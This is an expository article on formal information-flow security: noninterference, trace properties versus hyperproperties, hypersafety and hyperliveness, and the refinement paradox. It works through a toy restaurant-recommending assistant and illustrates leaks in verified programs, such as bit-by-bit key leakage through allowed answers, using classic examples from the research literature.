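# Security policies as hyperproperties and the refinement paradox

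## Traces, specifications and noninterference

Computer scientists use a requirement called noninterference to define confidentiality. A system meets it when secret information makes no difference to what an outside observer sees. Noninterference applies to the whole set of runs that a program could produce, whereas most requirements, such as "never divide by zero", apply to each run separately. This difference affects both how people can specify secure systems and how they can build them.

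Suppose an assistant program can read its owner's private diary, which contains one secret bit, 1 if the owner is ill and 0 if well. When a friend asks where to eat, the assistant publicly recommends restaurant A or restaurant B. The friend sees the recommendation but not the diary. What must be true of the assistant for the friend to learn nothing about the bit?

### Traces and trace properties

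A trace records one execution of a system as a sequence of states or events. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) used infinite sequences of states, in which each state after the first results from a single step of the program. If a program stops, its final state repeats forever. Only two facts about an execution of the diary assistant matter here, the bit and the recommendation, so a pair such as (0, A) can stand for a whole trace. The four conceivable traces are (0, A), (0, B), (1, A) and (1, B).

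In this theory, a system is the set of all traces that a program or machine can produce. Unlike the everyday notion of a system, this definition ignores the code, so two different programs with the same traces count as one system. An assistant that always recommends restaurant A is the set {(0, A), (1, A)}. An assistant that might recommend either restaurant, whatever the diary contains, is the set of all four traces.

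A trace property is also a set of traces, namely the acceptable ones. A system T has the property P when every trace of T is in P, that is, when T ⊆ P. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that forbids any network write after a file read. The corresponding set contains every trace t that has no positions i < j with a file read at t[i] and a network write at t[j]. Checking a trace against this rule requires only that trace. Access control and guaranteed service are also trace properties. Access control requires each operation in the trace to be within the requester's rights, and guaranteed service requires every request to eventually receive an answer.

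A trace that breaks the network rule does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Alpern and Schneider used this idea to define a safety property as one where every trace outside the property has a finite beginning whose continuations all lie outside it too. Guaranteed service has no such moment of failure, because however long a request has waited, the answer may still come. It is a liveness property, which means that every finite beginning has at least one continuation that lies in the property. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property. "Every request receives an answer within ten seconds" is a safety property, provided that the states include a clock, because a trace is beyond repair once a request has gone ten seconds without an answer.

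Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, "the program stops with the right answer" combines a safety property (the program never stops with a wrong answer) with a liveness property (it stops). Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every trace except those that are in S but not in P. The intersection of S and L is P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If some finite beginning had none, all its continuations would lie in S and outside P, and removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which contradicts the choice of S.

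The distinction between safety and liveness matters in practice because they require different proofs. To prove a safety property, one finds an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove a liveness property, one finds a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever.

### High, low and the deletion test

Security researchers sort information into two levels, high for secrets and low for whatever an outside observer supplies or sees. The diary bit is high, while the friend's question and the assistant's recommendation are low. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003), a survey of three decades of research, describes noninterference for programs as the requirement that a change in the high input must not change the low output.

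Access control, the more familiar protection, does not achieve this. It determines who may open the diary, but once the assistant, which is allowed to open it, has done so, the access rules do not limit what it does with the contents. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that access control also cannot identify which programs will not leak, so it cannot grant access only to those.

A program can also leak a secret without copying it. Sabelfeld and Myers discuss a fragment of code that sets a public variable to 0 and then, if a secret bit is 1, sets the public variable to 1. No instruction copies the secret, but the public variable always ends up equal to it. When the secret is 0, the second assignment doesn't run, so a monitor that checks assignments as they happen has no violation to detect. The diary assistant could leak in the same way by recommending B if the owner is ill and A otherwise.

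The general definition comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. Their idea was to imagine the same history with the high users' commands deleted, and to require that low users would have seen no difference. They model the system as a state machine with a fixed initial state. One function gives the next state when a user issues a command, and another gives the output that a user sees in a given state. Now take any sequence w of commands, each tagged with the user who issued it. Write view(w, u) for what user u sees after the machine has processed w, and delete(w, G) for the sequence that remains when one strikes out every command from the group of users G. The group G does not interfere with another group G′ when

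view(w, u) = view(delete(w, G), u)

for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

Goguen and Meseguer define a security policy as a set of such assertions. Military classification, for example, is the requirement that users at a higher level never interfere with users at a lower one. The definition also applies to kinds of command instead of groups of users. In one of their examples, the commands for creating, writing, changing and deleting a file do not interfere with some user, and the file does not exist at the start. That user must then always find that the file does not exist, no matter what anyone else has done, so the policy hides the file's existence as well as its contents.

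Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, stated the definition more cleanly, using a function called "purge" to do the deleting. Rushby treats the observer as an experimenter who performs some action and tries to work out from the output what happened earlier. The system is secure if the observer cannot distinguish the full history from the purged one by any such experiment. Noninterference specifies the desired result and leaves the mechanism open. Rushby favours this over older access-control models, which describe a mechanism, because it is easy to construct obviously insecure systems that comply with those models to the letter.

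In the diary example, suppose that the owner enters the bit by a command. Noninterference requires that the friend receive the same recommendation if that command is removed. But if the diary was already in the machine's memory at the start, there is no command to remove, and an assistant that read the entire diary aloud could pass the test. Von Oheimb's *Information Flow Control Revisited* complements noninterference with nonleakage, a notion for systems of this kind. A simpler remedy is to treat the initial values of secret variables as part of the high input, as Sabelfeld and Myers do for programs. In what follows, the diary bit is a high input in this sense.

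A second limitation is harder to remove. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the output function covers everything the system gives its users, and they set aside other ways users might learn something. Real systems have many of these. Sabelfeld and Myers mention examples such as running time and power consumption, and conclude that a system protects secrets only relative to some model of what observers can see. If the assistant takes longer to answer when the owner is ill, the leak won't appear in a model that records only the recommendation.

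The same definition can be reversed to cover integrity, by requiring that untrusted information not influence trusted results. Both directions are still in use. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a probabilistic form of noninterference for every program in a small language for writing language-model agents, including agents that generate and run their own code.

### Open choices and refinement

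Goguen and Meseguer's machine is deterministic, meaning that the same commands always produce the same output. Descriptions of systems often leave some choices open. A specification of the diary assistant, for example, might require only that it recommend A or B. This kind of open choice, with no probabilities attached, is called nondeterminism. A program that tosses a coin to decide would comply with the specification, and so would a program that always recommends A.

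One good reason to leave choices open in a specification is to give the implementer freedom. If either restaurant will do, the programmer can pick whichever is quicker to look up. Another is that the person writing the specification may not know how a choice will be made. For example, they usually cannot predict the order in which a scheduler will run processes that share a computer. Clarkson and Schneider consider it reasonable to let observers see the effects of such scheduling, provided secret information cannot influence the scheduler. They also note that open choices can represent unknown probabilities.

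Specification writers often know what determines a choice but omit it to keep the description short. For example, a machine may pay out change in either of two combinations of coins, depending on how someone loaded it that morning. A description that leaves out the loading has to present the outcome as open. A reader therefore can't tell from an open choice in a specification whether the choice in the finished system will be fixed, random or dependent on something the description omits.

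To write a program is, among other things, to settle these choices. Programmers commonly do it in stages, replacing a specification by a more definite one until a computer can execute the result. Each stage is a refinement: one specification refines another when it permits only behaviour that the other also permits, so that its traces are a subset of the original traces. (Where the two differ in vocabulary, for instance because the original describes a queue and the program uses an array, a function first translates the program's traces into the terms of the original.)

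The loosest specification of the diary assistant consists of all four traces. The assistant does not control what is in the diary, so a usable refinement must keep at least one trace for each value of the bit. Nine subsets do so, including the full set. Four of the nine, including "always recommend A", fix the recommendation for each value of the bit.

Refinement is popular because it preserves every trace property. The proof takes two lines:

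If T has the trace property P, then T ⊆ P.

If T′ refines T, then T′ ⊆ T, and therefore T′ ⊆ P.

This argument holds whatever P requires. It covers liveness too, because refinement removes whole traces and never shortens one. If every request in the original traces eventually receives an answer, the same is true of the traces that remain. A team can therefore prove the network rule once, for a short and readable specification, and afterwards check only that each stage refines the one before.

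Goguen and Meseguer likewise suggested verifying a security policy for a high-level specification, then verifying that the underlying machine correctly implements it, through intermediate stages if necessary. If "correctly implements" means refinement, the two-line proof justifies this approach for policies that are trace properties.

Noninterference is not a trace property, because it requires traces to be related to one another in a certain way, and no set of acceptable traces can express that. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for requirements on whole systems, including requirements of this kind. The refinement paradox also follows from the fact that noninterference is not a trace property. A specification can be secure, by a reasonable definition, while a program that does only what the specification allows reveals the secret. Researchers have responded to the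 paradox in four main ways. One is to forbid specifications that leave open any choice the low observer could see. Another is to allow such choices but accept only refinements that also keep the secrets. A third is to assign a probability to every choice and require that the secret not affect the probabilities of any low observations. The last is to check the finished system directly, by comparing its executions with one another, instead of relying on it to inherit security from the specification.

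## Why noninterference cannot be judged one execution at a time

An assistant that recommends A when its owner is well and B when its owner is ill reveals the diary bit. An auditor who examined only the run (0, A) would find nothing wrong, because an assistant that always recommends A produces the same run. The run (1, B) would pass too, because an assistant that always recommends B produces it. The auditor can detect the leak only by comparing the two runs.

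McLean (1994) concluded in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* that many security definitions are sets of trace sets, not sets of traces. McLean wanted to predict which guarantees hold when engineers connect secure systems, but the existing theory, by Abadi and Lamport, covered only trace properties. McLean credits Jim Gray with first pointing out that that theory does not cover these security definitions. Clarkson and Schneider built a general theory on the same idea in 2008, and the journal version is Clarkson and Schneider (2010).

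### Policies as sets of systems

A system T has a trace property P when T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty H is a set of systems, that is, a set of sets of traces, and T satisfies H when T ∈ H. Any requirement that each system either meets or fails defines a hyperproperty, the set of systems that meet it.

Every trace property P has a corresponding hyperproperty, which Clarkson and Schneider call its lift and write [P]. The lift must contain every system that has P and no other systems. A system has P when it is a subset of P, so [P] is the powerset of P, the set of all its subsets. For example, the trace property "the assistant recommends A" is the set {(0, A), (1, A)}. Its lift has four members: the set itself, {(0, A)}, {(1, A)} and the empty set, which belongs to every lift although it isn't a system.

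Most hyperproperties are not lifts. The diary assistant has four conceivable traces, which form 16 sets, so there are 16 trace properties. A hyperproperty is a set of these sets, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 hyperproperties, of which only 16 are lifts. Noninterference is a trace property exactly when it is one of those lifts.

Clarkson and Schneider argue that adding another level of sets beyond hyperproperties would not make more requirements expressible. Each system either meets a given requirement or does not, and the systems that meet it form a hyperproperty. Some requirements concern several systems at once, for example that a group of programs do the same job with different internals. One can treat those programs, running side by side, as a single system whose states are tuples, so a hyperproperty is again enough.

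### Three definitions

For a trace t, let highin(t) be its sequence of high inputs and low(t) its sequence of low events, both inputs and outputs. Let ε be the empty sequence, and let SM be the set of all systems that deterministic state machines produce. Clarkson and Schneider express Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference as

GMNI = {T ∈ SM : for every t ∈ T there is a t′ ∈ T with highin(t′) = ε and low(t′) = low(t)}.

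Noninterference requires that for every run of the machine there is also a run without any high inputs in which the low user supplies and sees exactly the same things. This is the deletion test, except that we look for the purged run among the system's own traces. Suppose the owner enters the diary bit by a command, and let (–, A) be a run in which the owner enters nothing and the assistant recommends A. The system {(–, A), (0, A), (1, A)} passes. The system {(–, A), (0, A), (1, B)} fails because it contains (1, B) but not (–, B).

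McCullough devised generalized noninterference for systems with open choices. In McLean's formulation, which Clarkson and Schneider adopt, it is

GNI = {T : for all t₁, t₂ ∈ T there is a t₃ ∈ T with highin(t₃) = highin(t₁) and low(t₃) = low(t₂)}.

For any two runs, the system must also have a run that combines the high inputs of the first with the low events of the second. Low observers therefore cannot rule out any sequence of high inputs that occurs in some run, whatever they see. McLean's formulation is slightly weaker than McCullough's original, which also required that a change in the high inputs affect the high outputs only from that point onwards.

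Observational determinism compares runs more strictly. Write s ~ s′ when the low observer cannot tell the states s and s′ apart, and t ≈ t′ when the low observer cannot tell the two traces apart. Then, following a definition by Zdancewic and Myers,

OD = {T : for all t, t′ ∈ T, if t[0] ~ t′[0] then t ≈ t′}.

This version of observational determinism requires that two runs that initially look alike to the low observer continue to look alike. The relation ≈ ignores repetitions of a state. It also lets one run stop before the other, so a system can satisfy the definition and still leak information by failing to terminate.

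In the diary example, the friend always asks the same question, so all runs start alike. Observational determinism therefore permits only one recommendation across all runs. Generalized noninterference permits two, as long as both are possible for each value of the bit.

| Assistant | Traces | Generalized noninterference | Observational determinism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends A | (0, A), (1, A) | satisfied | satisfied |
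| May recommend either, whatever the bit | all four | satisfied | violated |
| Recommends A if the owner is well, B if ill | (0, A), (1, B) | violated | violated |
| May recommend either if the owner is well, B if ill | (0, A), (0, B), (1, B) | violated | violated |

The assistant in the last row sometimes leaks the bit. If it recommends A, the friend can tell that the owner is well, because the trace (1, A) is missing. A recommendation of B leaves the friend uncertain. Of the nine sets of traces that cover both values of the bit, three satisfy generalized noninterference and two satisfy observational determinism.

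The second row shows a drawback of the stricter definition, observational determinism. An assistant that tosses a coin reveals nothing about the diary, but it violates the definition because two runs that start alike can end differently. The same problem arises in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025), which models a system for reviewing articles. The requirement that equal low inputs give equal low outputs holds in that model only if the editor always makes the same decision on the same information.

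### The proof from a single trace

Neither observational determinism nor generalized noninterference is a trace property. The proof begins with any trace t and the system {t}, whose only execution is t.

{t} satisfies observational determinism, because the only comparison to make is between t and itself.

{t} satisfies generalized noninterference, because t₁ and t₂ are both t, and t₃ can be t as well.

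Suppose that some trace property P were equivalent to observational determinism. For every trace t, the system {t} satisfies observational determinism, so {t} ⊆ P. P therefore contains every trace, and every system satisfies it. But the system {(0, A), (1, B)} violates observational determinism, so no such P exists. The same argument and counterexample work for generalized noninterference.

The proof does not depend on systems like {t}, which is artificial because no usable assistant has (0, A) as its only run. It requires only that every trace occur in some secure system. The assistant that always recommends A satisfies both definitions, so an equivalent trace property would have to contain (0, A) and (1, A). The assistant that always recommends B also satisfies both, so the property would have to contain (0, B) and (1, B) as well. It would then contain all four traces, so the leaky assistant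 would satisfy it.

This version of the argument also covers Goguen and Meseguer's definition, which a system with a single trace usually fails. The systems {(–, A), (0, A), (1, A)} and {(–, B), (0, B), (1, B)} both pass the deletion test. Together they contain every trace of {(–, A), (0, A), (1, B)}, which fails the test.

McLean reached the same conclusion differently. A system that contains all traces satisfies the requirement that every low behaviour be possible together with every high behaviour. If we keep only the traces in which each high input reappears as a low output one step later, the resulting system reveals its high inputs and violates the requirement. Removing traces never makes a system violate a trace property it satisfied before, so the requirement is not a trace property. The single-trace proof works for both generalized noninterference and observational determinism, but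 McLean's argument works only for the former, because removing traces preserves observational determinism.

Tools for checking designs have the same limitation. Alloy, a language and analyser for software models, could check a requirement only on one trace at a time, so *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* adds a way to quantify over whole traces. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, surveys a family of logics that also quantify over traces. The best known, HyperLTL, adds "for all traces" and "there is a trace" to the front of formulas in a standard logic for single traces. Observational determinism needs only "for all", while generalized noninterference also needs "there is", and this difference largely determines what is needed to show that a system is insecure.

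### Violations that a few runs can prove

A tester can run a system T for a while, stop it, reset it and run it again. After any finite time the tester has a finite set M of finite traces. Clarkson and Schneider write M ≤ T when each trace in M is the beginning of some trace in T. T may well have runs that the tester has not seen.

A safety property is one where every bad trace has a finite beginning that nothing later can repair. To define hypersafety, Clarkson and Schneider replace that single beginning by a finite set of them. A hyperproperty H is hypersafety when

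for every T ∉ H there is a finite set M of finite traces with M ≤ T, such that T′ ∉ H for every T′ with M ≤ T′.

Every violation shows up in finitely many unfinished runs, and it remains a violation however those runs continue and whatever other runs are added.

Observational determinism is a hypersafety property. If a system violates it, two of its runs start out looking the same to the low observer and later look different. The tester can stop both runs just after the first visible difference. Any system that can produce these two partial runs violates observational determinism, whatever else it does. In the diary example, (0, A) and (1, B) are such a pair.

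A hyperproperty is k-safety when at most k traces are always enough to prove a violation. Observational determinism is 2-safety but not 1-safety, because any single trace is compatible with it. The 1-safety hyperproperties are exactly the lifts of ordinary safety properties. These terms have become standard in research on program verification. For example, *Hyper Separation Logic (extended version)* (2026) describes noninterference as 2-hypersafety, meaning a property of all pairs of executions. In practice, k matters because one can check a k-safety requirement as an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system.

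Larger values of k come up in secret sharing. Suppose a system splits a secret into k shares, and anyone who has all k can reconstruct it. The policy is that the system must not output all k shares across all its executions. If each run outputs a single share, the tester needs k runs to prove a violation, because after k − 1 runs at least one share is still missing, and the system might never output it.

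Clarkson and Schneider use the same secret-sharing example to show that some hypersafety requirements have no fixed k. Suppose a policy says that, for every k, a system that splits a secret into k shares must not output all of them. Any violation involves a particular k, so a finite set of runs proves it. But no single number of runs is enough for every violation, because a system might split its secret into more shares than that.

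### Violations that further runs could repair

Suppose a tester has seen the runs (0, A) and (1, B) and wants to know whether the assistant satisfies generalized noninterference. The two runs look suspicious, but they don't prove a violation, because the assistant may also be able to produce (0, B) and (1, A), which the tester hasn't seen yet. If it can, it satisfies the definition.

Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty H hyperliveness when

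for every finite set M of finite traces there is a T′ ∈ H with M ≤ T′.

No finite amount of testing can show that a system violates generalized noninterference. Any finite set of observations can be extended to the system that contains all traces, which satisfies the policy because it has every combination of high inputs and low events.

The result holds for a large family of security definitions. These definitions are possibilistic, meaning they consider only which observations are possible, not how likely they are. They typically require each low observation to be compatible with a large set of high behaviours. McLean orders several of them by strength. The strongest, separability, requires that any high behaviour, including its outputs, be possible with any low behaviour. Generalized noninterference is weaker because it lets the high outputs vary.

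Mantel argued that every possibilistic definition of information flow can be expressed by a closure operator, a rule that takes a set of traces and adds whichever others the definition requires. If so, all of these definitions are hyperliveness. Any finite set of finite traces can be made into a set of infinite traces by repeating each trace's last state forever. Applying the closure operator to this set produces one that satisfies the definition and still contains the extended traces, because the operator only adds traces.

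Adding behaviour can repair a leak because the added runs give the friend another possible explanation for what the assistant did. With (1, A) and (0, B) in the system, the friend cannot tell from either recommendation whether the owner is ill. The protection is weak if the added runs are rare. An assistant that almost always recommends A when its owner is well and B when its owner is ill satisfies generalized noninterference, as long as the opposite recommendation remains possible in both cases.

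Hyperliveness also differs from the liveness of a single trace, which requires something to happen later. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) points out that generalized noninterference is hyperliveness even though the condition it places on the three traces is a safety property. If a proposed t₃ fails to match the high inputs of t₁ or the low events of t₂, the mismatch occurs at a definite moment, but a tester can never finish searching for a better t₃. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) notes that for every hyperliveness requirement, some set of traces satisfies it. A contradictory requirement therefore cannot be hyperliveness.

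In 2008 Clarkson and Schneider classified Goguen and Meseguer's definition as hypersafety, although its formula also contains a "there is", which might suggest hyperliveness. They did so because the machine is deterministic. If it recommends A when the owner enters nothing and B when the owner enters 1, the missing run (–, B) can never turn up, because the machine always recommends A without the command. In the later version, Clarkson and Schneider found a technical fault in this classification. Their definition of hypersafety covers all systems, including nondeterministic ones, and some violations in this wider class leave no conclusive finite evidence. For example, a system may fail only because it is nondeterministic. They repaired the fault by defining hypersafety relative to a chosen class of systems. Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference is hypersafety for the class of deterministic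 state machines.

### Requirements that combine both

Clarkson and Schneider prove that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a hypersafety property and a hyperliveness property. This extends Alpern and Schneider's theorem that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

Let S be the set of systems T for which every finite piece of evidence M ≤ T could also have come from some member of H. A system outside S can produce finite evidence that no member of H could produce. Every other system that can produce this evidence is also outside S, so S is a hypersafety property.

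Let L contain every member of H and everything outside S. L is hyperliveness because any finite evidence M extends to a member of L. If some member of H could produce M, that member is in L. If none could, every system that produces M is outside S and therefore in L.

Every member of H is in S, since its evidence comes from a member of H, namely itself. The systems in both S and L are therefore exactly the members of H.

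Bueno and Clarkson have checked this theorem and several of the others with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. *Formalization of security* (2026), a survey of machine-checked security proofs, finds relatively few that consider hyperproperties, despite their importance in security.

Some definitions of noninterference need both parts. For example, an assistant might recommend A if its owner is well and never answer if its owner is ill. A friend who could wait forever would learn whether the owner is ill. Termination-sensitive noninterference forbids this by requiring that any two runs that start alike for the low observer either both run forever or both finish with the same visible result.

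This requirement is not hypersafety, because finite evidence cannot always establish a violation. However long the tester has waited for an answer from the assistant whose owner is ill, the answer A may still come, and then the two runs would agree. The requirement is not hyperliveness either, because once two runs have finished with different visible results, A in one and B in the other, no additional run can undo the violation.

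Cecchetti (2025), in *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage*, shows that a closely related requirement, progress-sensitive noninterference, is the intersection of two simpler ones. Progress-sensitive noninterference applies to programs that produce visible events as they run and may never stop. It requires two runs with indistinguishable inputs to look the same at every stage. The first of the simpler requirements, progress-insensitive noninterference, is hypersafety. It requires the visible events of the two runs to agree for as long as both runs keep producing them. The second, leakage-free progress, is hyperliveness. It requires the visible events so far to determine whether another will follow. Leakage-free progress is a poor policy by itself because it allows a program to publish its secret and then stop. Cecchetti checked the intersection result with the proof assistant Rocq but did not verify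 the classification of the two parts.

Many tools enforce only the progress-insensitive requirement, because the stronger, progress-sensitive one severely restricts loops that might not end. Cecchetti gives the example of a phone app that draws a map of nearby attractions and is supposed to reveal only the user's region to its server. Malicious code could make the app loop forever at chosen locations. A progress-insensitive check would accept the app, although the server could learn something about the user's exact position from the app's silence.

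The intersection theorem guarantees that such a division exists, but the division is not always useful to an engineer. Robust declassification applies to programs that release some secrets on purpose, and it forbids an attacker from influencing what those programs release. Its definition compares four runs, which combine two secrets with two attacks. Cecchetti shows that this policy, too, is neither hypersafety nor hyperliveness. However, its progress-insensitive part is not hypersafety, so the policy does not divide as neatly, and Cecchetti leaves finding a better division to future work.

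### Requirements outside confidentiality

Hyperproperties are not peculiar to secrets. A service contract might promise that the mean response time over all executions is at most one second:

RT = {T : the mean of all response times in all traces of T is at most 1}.

A limit on mean response time is not a trace property, since whether a slow response is acceptable depends on the other runs. It is hyperliveness. If a tester sees one response that takes five seconds, nine others averaging half a second would bring the mean down to 0.95 seconds, so the contract may still hold. The formula treats all traces as equally likely, and Clarkson and Schneider note that a realistic version would need probabilities.

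Small changes in wording move the response time requirement to a different class. "The mean response time within each execution is at most one second" is a trace property, because one can check each run separately. "No response ever takes longer than one second" is a safety property, because it sets a deadline. McLean reports that Abadi and Lamport knew that mean response time over all executions was not a trace property, but were not troubled by this because the average over a long run approximates it well. McLean saw no equally convenient substitute for the security definitions. One could call a trace secure if its low events do not help to compute its high inputs, but this would lose the simplicity that makes possibilistic definitions attractive.

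Engineers compare executions in other fields too. One of Finkbeiner's examples is a code for sending data over a noisy channel, where the encodings of any two different messages must differ in at least a given number of places. No single encoding can show whether the code meets this requirement.

Security textbooks usually sort requirements into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Clarkson and Schneider's division into hypersafety and hyperliveness does not follow these categories. Confidentiality can be hypersafety, as with observational determinism, or hyperliveness, as with generalized noninterference. Availability can also be either, depending on whether the contract limits the maximum or the mean response time.

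### What the theory assumes

Clarkson and Schneider's claim that hyperproperties express every security policy follows from their definitions. They define a system as a set of traces and a policy as a property of systems, so every policy is a set of sets of traces, or a hyperproperty. The claim is substantive only to the extent that sets of traces capture what matters about real systems.

Sets of traces can often capture what a definition of noninterference depends on, if each state contains enough information. A trace that records only inputs and outputs, for example, omits when the system made its choices. One machine may choose between two outputs at the start and another at the last moment, yet both produce the same two sequences of events. Some definitions of noninterference treat such machines differently. Clarkson and Schneider accommodate these definitions by recording the machine's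 internal states and transitions in the trace, and they encode probabilities in a similar way. Every model of computation they considered has such an encoding, but they do not know whether all models do.

The link between hyperproperties and information flow is likewise an observation about the definitions proposed so far. All the information-flow policies that Clarkson and Schneider examined are hyperproperties and not trace properties. They believe this is not a coincidence, because information flow concerns correlations between executions. Proving this would require a general definition of an information-flow policy, and researchers have not agreed on one. The single-trace proof does not depend on such a definition, but it applies only to particular policies whose formulas one can write down and check.

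## How a secure specification can have an insecure implementation

A specification that lets the diary assistant recommend either restaurant, whatever the diary contains, satisfies generalized noninterference. Suppose a programmer implements it so that the assistant recommends A when the owner is well and B when the owner is ill. Both traces of this program, (0, A) and (1, B), are among the four that the specification allows, so the program is a correct refinement, but the friend can work out exactly what is in the diary from the recommendation.

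A secure specification can have an insecure refinement, which computer scientists call the refinement paradox. Clarkson and Schneider illustrate it with a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h, and that leaves the choice open. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever h is, so the system satisfies the policy that the possible outputs must not depend on secrets. But one of its refinements always outputs h, which violates the policy. Removing h from the specification would not prevent this. Because h is always 0 or 1, the specification "output 0 or 1" has the same traces and therefore the same refinements, including the one that always outputs h.

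Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* illustrates the refinement paradox with program statements. An observer can see the variable v but not the variable h, and both take values from a set T. The observer learns nothing about h from the statement "choose v from T". Ordinary refinement lets a programmer replace that statement with "set v to h", which lets the observer learn the value of h by looking at v.

The standard theory permits this replacement because it treats open choices as demonic, meaning that the worst alternative might always occur. Anyone who accepts the specification must therefore accept every alternative, so a program that takes only some of them is also acceptable. This reasoning is sound for requirements on a single run, such as "v ends up in T", but it fails for secrecy, which depends partly on what else the program could have done.

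A refinement can reveal a secret even if the program outputs nothing. "Always choose the password 12345" refines "choose any password", but anyone who has read the program knows the password. McIver and Morgan, in *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, classify "set h to 0" as insecure for this reason, although it reveals nothing about h's previous value.

### The origin of the problem

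Morgan credits the paradox to Jacob's 1988 paper on security specifications, but the usual reference is Jacob's 1989 paper on deriving secure components. Mantel writes in *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* (2001) that Jacob identified two difficulties in the 1989 paper.

Refinement can make a secure system insecure or an insecure system secure. Both happen in the diary example. If we start with all four traces and delete any one of them, the assistant leaks. If we then delete a second trace, but keep one for each value of the bit, the assistant may either always make the same recommendation, which is secure, or always reveal the bit.

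Developers also cannot deal with several observers one at a time. Suppose the assistant privately recommends restaurant A or B to each of two friends, Ana and Ben. If the owner is well, Ana gets A and Ben gets either. If the owner is ill, one friend gets A and the other gets B, and either friend may be the one who gets A. Ben learns nothing about the owner's health, but Ana can tell that the owner is ill whenever she gets B. A developer can stop this leak by deleting the trace in which Ana gets B. But then Ben always gets B when the owner is ill, so whenever he gets A, he can tell that the owner is well.

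By 1991, refinement was known not to preserve security. In *On the refinement of non-interference*, Graham-Cumming and Sanders (1991) proposed a method of specification under which it would. Mantel explains that, because refinement does not preserve security, developers must either prove security again from scratch at every stage, which takes too much effort, or wait until the design is finished, when they may have to forbid so much behaviour that the system becomes useless. The problem remains a research topic, and Kammüller (2024), in *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, describes it as old and difficult.

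### How many implementations leak

*Whither Specifications as Programs* (Naumann and Ngo, 2019) gives an example small enough to count every case. A program has two one-bit variables, one high and one low. We write a state as two digits, with the high bit first, and a trace as an initial state followed by a final state. The specification keeps the high bit unchanged and lets the low bit end as either 0 or 1, which gives eight traces.

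This specification satisfies possibilistic noninterference, which requires that any final low value that is possible from one initial state also be possible from every other initial state with the same low bit. Removing four of the eight traces produces a program that copies the secret to the output:

| Initial state | Final states that the specification allows | Final state in the leaking program |
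|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 or 01 | 00 |
| 01 | 00 or 01 | 00 |
| 10 | 10 or 11 | 11 |
| 11 | 10 or 11 | 11 |

Of the 16 deterministic implementations that accept every input, 12 leak. There are 2⁴ = 16 because an implementation must pick one of two final states for each of the four initial states. An implementation is secure if the final low bit depends only on the initial low bit. Four implementations meet this condition: they set the low bit to 0, set it to 1, leave it alone or flip it.

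Of the 12 leaking programs, four reveal the high bit only when the low bit starts as 0, and another four only when it starts as 1. A tester who always started with the low bit at 0 would miss a third of the leaking programs. The remaining four always reveal the high bit, though not always by copying it. One flips the low bit exactly when the high bit is 1, so an observer who knows how the low bit started can work out the high bit.

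The count generalizes easily. Suppose that there is one public input, that the secret has n possible values, and that the specification allows any of m outputs. A deterministic implementation assigns one of the m outputs to each of the n secret values, so there are mⁿ implementations. The secure ones assign the same output to every secret value, so there are m of them. The secure share is

m / mⁿ = 1 / mⁿ⁻¹.

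For the diary assistant, n and m are both 2, so half of the four implementations are secure. For a program that reads a four-digit PIN and answers yes or no, n is 10,000 and m is 2. Only two of its 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ implementations are secure, the one that always answers yes and the one that always answers no.

The result is similar if we include implementations that leave some choices open. For each of the n secret values, an implementation can keep any of the 2ᵐ − 1 non-empty sets of outputs. This gives (2ᵐ − 1)ⁿ implementations, of which 2ᵐ − 1 satisfy generalized noninterference. For the diary assistant, these are the counts of nine and three given earlier.

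These shares show only how little the specification does to exclude the insecure programs. They are not probabilities that a real program will leak, because programmers don't pick implementations at random, and someone with no reason to consult the PIN will probably write one of the two secure programs.

### Leaks in correct programs

A yes-or-no answer can reveal at most one bit, but a program that gives many such answers can reveal much more. In *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, Jaeger and Hardin (2009) imagine a malicious developer who wants to plant a leak in a program and still deliver a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. Their example uses the B method, in which developers refine a specification in stages and prove each stage correct.

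A simple example is a specification with a single operation, which returns either true or false. A malicious developer adds a hidden variable that initially holds a private key, treated as a number. Each call returns true if the number is even and false if it is odd, then halves the number and drops any remainder. The specification allows every answer, but each one reveals the next bit of the key. After 256 calls, the caller has an entire 256-bit key.

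In a more realistic example, a login system has an operation that lists the existing accounts. The specification requires each account to appear exactly once but leaves the order open. A malicious implementation sorts the list in ascending order if the administrator's password comes before a certain guess, and in descending order otherwise. By changing the guess and calling the operation again, its developer can repeatedly halve the range of possible passwords. If there are about a million possibilities and at least two accounts, 20 calls are enough to find the password.

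Leaks of this kind do not require a malicious developer. In Mantel's example, a system has two public events and one secret event, each of which can happen at most once, in any order. A designer adds a rule that one of the public events may happen only after the other public event or the secret event. An observer who sees the restricted event without first seeing the other public one then knows that the secret event has happened, even though the rule looks like an ordinary decision about the order of events.

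Software libraries can cause the same problem. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) considers a program whose threads share a stack, a data structure that returns the most recently stored item first. The program is secure if no scheduler can guarantee, by choosing which thread runs next, that a particular public variable ends up equal to the secret. This holds when each stack operation happens in a single indivisible step. Programmers often replace such a stack with a faster one whose operations take several steps and can overlap. The paper shows that switching to a published stack of this kind makes the program insecure, even though the new stack is a correct refinement of the indivisible one.

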